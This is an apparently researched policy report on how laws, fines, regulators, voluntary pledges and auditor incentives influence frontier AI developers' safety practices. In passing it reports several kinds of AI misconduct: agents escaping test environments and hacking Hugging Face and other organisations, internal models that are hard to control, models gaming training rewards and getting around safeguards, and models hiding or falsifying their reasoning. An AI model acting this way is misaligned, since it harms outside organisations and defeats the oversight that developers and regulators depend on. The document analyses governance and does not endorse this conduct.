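California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure. They cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

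| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for the largest developers | Test models, reduce serious risks and secure models against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
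| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has written for itself, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Because a strict framework is easier to break than a vague one, the simplest way for a developer to reduce its risk of a fine is to promise less. The EU Act avoids some of this problem by requiring developers to reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks contain.

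### Whether developers did anything new

There is little evidence so far that these laws changed how developers test or secure their models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. If so, the law would mainly stop those companies from abandoning the practices later, and this effect would not be visible until one of them wanted to abandon them.

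In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Under SB 53, California could fine OpenAI if the watchdog was right, where previously the dispute would have been about a broken promise, but much depends on the framework's wording.

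xAI is the clearest candidate for a developer that changed its disclosure because of the EU rules. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, then published one on August 20, less than three weeks after the EU duties began to apply. It had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code, though not the chapters on transparency and copyright. But publishing the framework did not lead xAI to anticipate the very predictable kind of abuse behind the Grok scandal four months later.

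Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's score on the Future of Life Institute's index still rose by 0.26 between July 2025 and July 2026. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed the whole code, rose by an average of 0.15, and xAI's fell by 0.58. These scores give no sign that signing made developers safer, but five companies are too few to show that the code had no effect, and Meta started from a low score. Meta also had to obey the Act itself, so the comparison tests only the effect of signing.

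Better evidence would come from the reports that developers send to the AI Office and to California, which receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Researchers could use these reports to check whether security spending or outside testing rose before each law took effect, and whether it rose more for covered models than for smaller ones. But most are confidential, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

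### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in under eight minutes, and New York's $3 million in about 23 minutes. If a new model brought in a tenth of the company's sales, delaying its release by a day would cost more than $18 million in revenue. A developer that weighed only the fine against lost revenue would therefore not delay a release by even a day to avoid one violation.

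The European maximum is far larger. It is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover above €500 million could be fined up to about 11 days of sales. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so for a company that is growing quickly the limit is a much smaller share of current sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $9 billion only at the end of 2025, so its revenue for the whole year was lower, and a fine decided in 2026 could not have exceeded $270 million, about a day and a half of its third-quarter sales that year. A fine decided in 2027 would be based on its much larger 2026 revenue.

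Developers may worry more about losing access to a market than about fines. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the EU's AI Act. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU (an invented figure), a 30-day ban there on all its models would cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue. Restrictions can also come quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok within days, while an investigation that ends in a fine can take years.

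State consumer law can also produce larger penalties than SB 53, because the number of violations can rise with the number of victims. If Kentucky proved one violation for each of 10,000 children, penalties of $2,000 each would total $20 million. That would be a serious loss for Character.AI, and a penalty large enough to bankrupt the company would raise the judgment-proof problem.

Disclosure laws can cost a developer money through lawsuits as well as fines. A published framework gives plaintiffs and judges a written standard of care, and a developer that ignored its own standard could find it much harder to defend a negligence lawsuit. SB 53 could therefore cost a careless developer more than its $1 million limit on fines suggests.

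### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission asked the two companies for details in October and is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is still assessing the replies.

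The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act applies. If the lawyers are right, a developer could reduce its legal exposure by keeping a dangerous model for internal use, even though these agents did their damage before any release.

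In the United States, the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30, a day after leading developers signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed both developers (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

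Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is the most direct statement by a developer that a regulator might lead it to change its systems, but the warning doesn't commit the company to any changes. Anthropic also didn't specify what would change or whether the new design would be safer.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers, so it could penalise a developer for exaggerating how safe its chatbot is. The developer could respond by improving the chatbot, but toning down the advertising is usually cheaper. The harm to Hugging Face did not come from being misled by OpenAI's advertisements, so the FTC would need to use its power over unfair practices to address harm of that kind.

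Anthropic also has reason to doubt that the FTC's main concern is safety. The company warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and its dispute with the Pentagon makes the warning plausible. A company that thinks officials are punishing it for its politics may hire lobbyists instead of security engineers.

### Which harms the law has reached

Legal pressure produced its quickest results where the victim was identifiable and the conduct left a record that people could examine. Garcia and the Raines could show a court what a chatbot had written to their sons, and anyone on X could see how Grok had altered a photograph. Each company could also make a narrow change without giving up much of its business. Character.AI could close one feature to one age group, OpenAI could add controls to teenagers' accounts, and xAI could block one kind of image.

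Adults who slowly become dependent on a chatbot are harder to protect in this way, because no single conversation does the damage. If a flattering chatbot tells someone not to apologize to a friend, the friend won't know there is anything to complain about. Private use is also difficult to police, as Reuters found when it tested Grok.

The law has done least about dangers that have not yet injured anyone. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that hacked Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report the breach under that provision. The EU code calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But if the research exemption applies, a developer whose agent escapes during a test may have no legal duty to tell the Commission, and the prospect of a fine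 gives it a reason not to.

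## Voluntary safety pledges under commercial and political pressure

Developers also make safety promises that no law requires. A developer may win praise for keeping these promises. Breaking one usually brings no fine, but it may embarrass the developer and give politicians a reason to regulate. These incentives are much weaker than a lawsuit or a lost contract, so how well developers have kept past pledges is a good guide to how much reputation alone can achieve.

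### What companies did after promising

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

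Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, though scores varied widely between commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

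| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the promise every company kept is also the one that helps to sell the product. A programme to catch dishonest employees costs money, and few customers would notice it. The 16 companies scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero.

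These scores measure what companies disclose, not how safe their systems are. A developer with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, though there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret, while one that described a programme and then neglected it could get full marks. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator.

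The scores also don't show what the pledges changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores mostly reflect what they were doing before they signed.

Repeated scoring should be a better test of whether embarrassment leads developers to improve, because a developer with a bad grade has time to change before the next one. The Future of Life Institute's index, described earlier, has graded seven developers three times. Their average rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 that December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026. Only Meta scored higher in the third edition than in the second. It may have responded to its poor grades, but new laws in Europe and California were also pressing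 it to improve. A developer could also raise its grade just by publishing more.

### Whether one safety framework leads to another

Some supporters of voluntary pledges expect a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a safeguard is practical and its rivals adopt something similar because staff, customers and officials come to expect it. Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company writes on its page about the policy that risk governance should be "exportable", so it evidently hoped that other developers would copy the framework.

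Others did publish frameworks, but governments were asking for them at the same time.

| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework | |
| November 2023 | | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, after asking developers for their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | At a summit in Seoul days later, companies promise to publish frameworks |
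| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework and xAI a draft | The Seoul promise falls due at a summit in Paris |

OpenAI is the company most likely to have imitated Anthropic, since its framework came three months after Anthropic's, but the British summit fell in between. The dates of the later frameworks fit the summits much better than they fit imitation. Meta and xAI published 17 months after Anthropic, in the month of the deadline. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, which is what one would expect from a company that mainly wanted to meet the deadline.

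The frameworks' contents fit imitation better. Gallagher notes that the main frameworks share a structure, requiring particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of risk. Anthropic's first version already worked this way. So governments probably explain much of the timing, while the early frameworks gave later ones a template. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Anthropic's example may have influenced its rivals more through those laws than through their wanting to match it.

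Companies with similarly structured safety frameworks are not necessarily equally cautious. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49 per cent of the time, just inside the limit.

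In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 the company released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said Deep Think ran on. When the Midas Project, the watchdog that publishes Gallagher's work, asked for new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the old ones applied. Google later added that it had done further tests and found the system safe to launch. The watchdog is a critic of these companies, but its complaint is hard to dismiss because outsiders could not check Google's answer.

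### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original framework made an unusually strong commitment to pause the development and release of its models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not include that unilateral commitment. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

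*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk it had hoped for. This admission damages the case for a race to the top on safety, because Anthropic was the developer that had most wanted such a race. The company argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

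Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. This is a weakness of a strict pledge when the developer runs its own tests. An alarming result would stop the company's work while its rivals carried on, so everyone involved has a reason to find the result less alarming. An outside tester could reduce that pressure without removing the promise to pause.

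The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Commercial competition, the reason Anthropic gives, is a much better explanation for the change than the ultimatum. The ultimatum is unlikely to have caused it, since a company does not rewrite a policy like this in a day, and the Pentagon was objecting to different restrictions.

OpenAI had made its own promises conditional ten months earlier, with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune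 (2025) reports that critics of the update included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The clause has some logic. Suppose Birch releases a model that will help anyone design a computer virus. Alder's refusal to help then prevents fewer attacks, because attackers can use Birch's model. This logic fails if the danger is that Alder's own system escapes its controls, since Birch's carelessness doesn't make that less harmful. If every developer has such a clause, one careless release can justify all of them reducing their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions are meant to limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

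Gallagher's sharpest criticism of Anthropic is about its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document the company published to comply with California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so only Anthropic's vague promises were legally enforceable while its detailed ones remained voluntary. OpenAI has also published a separate governance framework for the California and EU rules, and says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Both companies thus keep their more ambitious commitments separate from the ones they could be fined for breaking.

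Pledges have also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic revised its safety policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, then four times in the next four and a half months, according to the changelog it published with version 3.4. The revisions may be improvements, but critics have a harder time holding a company to a policy that changes almost monthly.

On November 18, 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe AI risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers cited its abandoned commitment to pause. The statement was about as publicly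 embarrassing as critics could make it, and it came just as the company was preparing to sell shares, but the sale still succeeded.

### Why rival chief executives called for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. The immediate trigger was Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic, but concern had been growing all summer. Meta had disclosed an incident of its own after the test escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and by September Anthropic's count of unauthorised intrusions had reached four.

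Some of the proposals for cooperation predated Coxon's resignation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called in July for a US-led body to set standards and test advanced models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing one before Coxon resigned, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The resignation probably made the executives speak more urgently and in public.

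In an essay, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Developers would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from the governments of democratic countries. He thought agreements with rival powers such as China would be harder. The most feasible of these would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

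Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ABC News reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's response is better evidence for the race to the top than the spread of safety frameworks is, because it came within days of a specific promise by a rival. But both companies were under the same public pressure, and agreeing to evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down. Neither Altman nor Amodei announced that his company would slow down alone.

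The hope of avoiding regulation does not explain these calls very well. Amodei asked for government intervention, Altman welcomed federal safety standards, and OpenAI backed a House bill that would require outside evaluators. They may have wanted rules partly because these would also bind their competitors. But President Trump had pushed back against the calls for a slowdown and Congress was deadlocked, so a federal law was not an immediate threat.

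Even a tough evaluator may achieve little unless someone also sets standards, receives reports of failed tests and requires developers to fix the problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own.

### The agreement with the White House

Two weeks later, on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord mentioned earlier, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four points in the accord's two-page text. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first dates for carrying out the points.

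| What the accord calls for | What the companies agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a timetable by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
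| An independent committee of the board that receives the findings | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The dates are the only visible result so far. They improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

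The accord also does not define who may be an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a narrow review that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions, as did the 2023 commitments.

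The internal team will also need the power to delay a release, because a company can meet the second point just by giving its worried employees a new title. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report from the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing.

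Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that developers should police themselves. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". It may already constrain developers slightly more than its wording implies. A developer that falsely claimed to have met its commitments could face an FTC case for deceiving consumers. A company might also hesitate to disappoint the task force, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk memo against Anthropic. But that pressure encourages developers to please the administration, which does not always make their systems safer.

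### Whether joint pledges hold better

Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause because its rivals had not made the same one. A joint pledge removes that excuse, and the race models discussed earlier give reasons to expect more from a common rule than from one developer's restraint. But most companies in the joint 2023 commitments published nothing to show that they protected their models from theft, and the joint promises made in Seoul did not prevent the disputes over releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI, or Anthropic's retreat from its promise.

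The five companies that signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord averaged 71 per cent in the study by Wang and colleagues, well above the overall average, so they may be more likely than most to keep the new promises. The accord's sixth signatory, xAI, has the weakest recent record. Chinese developers have not signed, so any signatory that wants to abandon the accord can point to a rival outside it.

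The accord also leaves out a limit on the pace of development, the promise that would demand the most from companies. The chief executives wanted such a limit in September, but the text they signed two weeks later covers only controls and audits. A company can do all four things the accord lists while developing new models as fast as before. That should make the accord easier to keep than Anthropic's old commitment, but keeping it may also change less.

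Companies that jointly pledged to slow down would need a way to see what the others were doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could reveal more if they were free to report what they saw. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board, so a rival may never learn that a safeguard has failed.

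## The case that the effects are weak or slow

Rewards and penalties may have little effect on safety, even when governments and customers want safer AI. One reason is delay, since the models that auditors examine under the White House accord may be out of date by the time the auditors report. Governments and customers may also be unable to tell whether a model is safe, or have no contact with the riskiest models. Developers may make safety choices for reasons unrelated to rewards and penalties, or value a lead over their rivals more than they fear any penalty.

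### How much changes during a court case

The evaluator METR tracks the progress of AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks. If that pace continues, time horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

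Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon each took roughly six months to reach a main ruling, long enough for a 3.2-fold rise. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the first of its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, in which time the rise would be about 22-fold. These duties cover uses such as hiring and lending, so the delay affects downstream firms more than developers, whose separate duties for general-purpose models already apply.

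The results depend heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196.5 days over the whole period it studied.

| Doubling time | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 3.2-fold | 22-fold |
| 131 days (January 2026, models since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 196.5 days (January 2026, whole period) | 1.9-fold | 5.6-fold |

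*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A 10 per cent change in the 3.6-month figure would put the 16-month rise between 16-fold and 31-fold. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, but an error that doubled all of them would not change the doubling time.

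In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold rises. A 22-fold rise in task length therefore does not make a model 22 times as capable or as dangerous.

Progress may also be slower on ordinary work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about research inside their companies. The extrapolations implied that the best models in September 2026 would complete 27-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. 27 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

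Courts and regulators may therefore have more time than METR's trend implies, but probably not for every danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results in training. Hacking depends on programming, so a rule about cyberattacks could go out of date faster than one about medical advice.

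The best answer to the argument from delay is that developers act before a verdict. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raine lawsuit, and at the latest pace METR has measured, AI time horizons would rise by only about a quarter in that time. Broad duties also stay relevant longer than technical ones. A rule that developers must protect their models from theft still applies to next year's models, while a rule naming a particular test may not.

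Developers can only anticipate a penalty if they have some idea what a court will decide, and the Character.AI settlements left that question open. A distant penalty also has less influence. If a developer demands a 30 per cent yearly return on its money, a $100 million fine due in three years matters to it about as much as a $46 million fine today.

### When buyers cannot recognise safety

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can lose its better products when only sellers know the quality. In his main example, used-car buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, known as a lemon, so both sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them.

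Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose half the models on sale have strong safeguards, cost $85 per customer to provide and are worth $100 to a buyer. The other half have weak safeguards, cost $50 and are worth $60. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $80. The careful developers lose money at that price, so they leave the market or drop their safeguards. Once buyers realise that only models with weak safeguards remain, they pay no more than $60.

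The buyer in this example would have benefited from the safeguards and been willing to pay for them. Buyers have even less reason to investigate safeguards that protect other people.

The real market is less bleak because customers learn some things from experience. A bank will eventually notice that its chatbot gives wrong answers, but it is unlikely to discover that the developer's security is too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. This gives developers more reason to improve accuracy than security.

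Safety test scores can be a poor guide to which developers have done more safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety tests with a measure of their general capability, calculated from tests of knowledge and reasoning. On many of the safety tests, including well-known ones for truthfulness and ethical judgement, more capable models scored higher. If the correlation between a safety score and capability is 0.9, capability accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in the score (0.9²). A government that bought the model with the best score would mostly be buying the most capable one, and might be rewarding a developer that had done no extra safety work.

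Researchers have since built tests that better separate safety from capability. In 2025, Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, the test of lying that xAI later used in its safety framework. It records a model's answer to a neutral question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure, so it does not count ignorance as dishonesty. Larger models were more accurate on the test but not more honest. But in April 2026 Arbel still described the overlap between safety and capability scores as an obstacle to writing clear standards.

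Outside evaluators can learn things that test scores don't show, but they cannot always publish them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence, so readers know that they have to trust METR's judgement.

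Not everyone shares that trust. Mills reported in September that some evaluators have close ties to the industry, and that AI researchers share a small pool of investors and funders.

Akerlof described several ways markets cope with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee is evidence of quality because it costs a careless seller more than a careful one. A developer that promised to pay for data leaks would be staking its own money on its security. A promise to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer is worth much less, so buyers have to rely on certification by someone else.

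### Why a bounty can ruin an audit

Certification works only if the auditors look hard enough to find problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a government that wants thorough audits but cannot tell which auditors are thorough. Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails in the model, because the threat of a thorough audit makes developers behave, which leaves auditors with nobody to catch.

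In the model, a thorough auditor loses 1 unit of money on each audit before any government payment, because good tools and staff are expensive. A cursory auditor breaks even. The thorough one catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and the cursory one never does. Developers can see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how careful to be.

Bova and colleagues compare the bounty with a fee that every auditor receives in advance and must return if it misses an unsafe developer. The table shows what each auditor earns if the bounty or fee is 1.2 units.

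| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: cursory auditor | Returnable fee: thorough auditor | Returnable fee: cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only when the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, the thorough auditor loses money in both rows, so auditors learn to be cursory and developers learn that they can be careless. A larger bounty would not help, because a thorough auditor would still have nobody to catch. Under the returnable fee, the thorough auditor earns 0.2 units for deterring carelessness, while the cursory auditor must return its fee when developers take advantage of its lax checks.

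The fee does not work perfectly. If developers are always careful, cursory auditors earn more than thorough ones, so auditing standards can fall until some developers become careless again. If developers are careless no matter who audits them, a thorough auditor loses money under either system at this payment level. The benefits are also weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and the real market for the most advanced models is closer to 10.

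The returnable fee also requires the government to discover failures that an auditor missed. That takes a well-staffed agency with good reports of AI incidents, and few bodies collect such reports now. Under the White House accord, the developers hire the auditors, so the government has no fee to take back. A government could get some of the same effect by barring an auditor from future work after it missed a serious problem, provided the auditor expected to lose enough business to care.

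### Models that customers never use

Customers can reward or punish a developer only for models they know about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

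An unreleased model can still be very valuable to its developer. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Developers also use AI to build better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

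A penalty aimed at releases can move risk inside the company instead of reducing it. Suppose selling a model would bring in $10 billion but expose the developer to $12 billion in expected legal costs, while using it for internal research is worth $6 billion whether or not it is sold. The developer will keep the model to itself. This protects the public from misuse by customers but does nothing to stop the model from escaping during a test. Mills attributes the Hugging Face hack to unreleased models.

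Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the problem is not limited to released models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that, to improve security, the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees still fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

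Governments can require developers to report on internal models as well as public ones. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 80 per cent between summaries, so an official who reads each summary promptly should not fall too far behind.

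These summaries have weaknesses. The developer carries out the assessments, most of the public never sees them, and California cannot use them to order a developer to stop. But the law also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers. This protection may matter more than the summaries, since Mills' article shows that staff know things about hidden models that no customer could find out.

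### Beliefs, staff and missing techniques

Many safety choices may have little to do with rewards from governments or customers. Two decisions by Anthropic's founders would be hard to explain by money alone. They left OpenAI and started a company around their concerns about AI long before banks and programmers were paying it billions of dollars. Later, when the Pentagon threatened them, they kept two restrictions that they could have dropped in exchange for a larger military contract.

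Staff beliefs also put pressure on developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that AI companies have since invited him to speak to their employees. He described a continuing internal debate in which people ask, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" This pressure is partly economic, because a developer that loses scarce researchers may fall behind, but the researchers may leave for reasons unrelated to pay.

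Arbel argues that a safety culture can come before regulation. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, for example, American nuclear companies set up their own organisation to improve safety, and it created professional standards before the government put them into law. But those companies had just seen how one operator's accident could threaten the whole industry, so their beliefs about safety had become hard to separate from their financial interests.

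Founders who care about safety can act on their beliefs for longer if customers and investors keep their company alive. To separate the effects of belief and incentive, researchers could look for safeguards that a developer kept after they became unprofitable. Anthropic kept its two military restrictions in such a case, but it abandoned its promise to pause.

A technical limit is harder to overcome than a lack of concern. As models become more capable, they find more ways to cheat to earn training rewards, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning models wrote before acting. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models now sometimes omit their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want to stop training new models.

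Even a huge penalty may not produce a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. In Baker's figures from the earlier model of safety spending, each $20 million divides the chance of a disaster by ten. If the same reduction took $20 billion, a developer facing an expected loss of $500 million would reduce that loss by only about $58,000 with its first $1 million of spending, so it would spend nothing. The expected loss would have to be more than 17 times as large for any safety spending to pay for itself.

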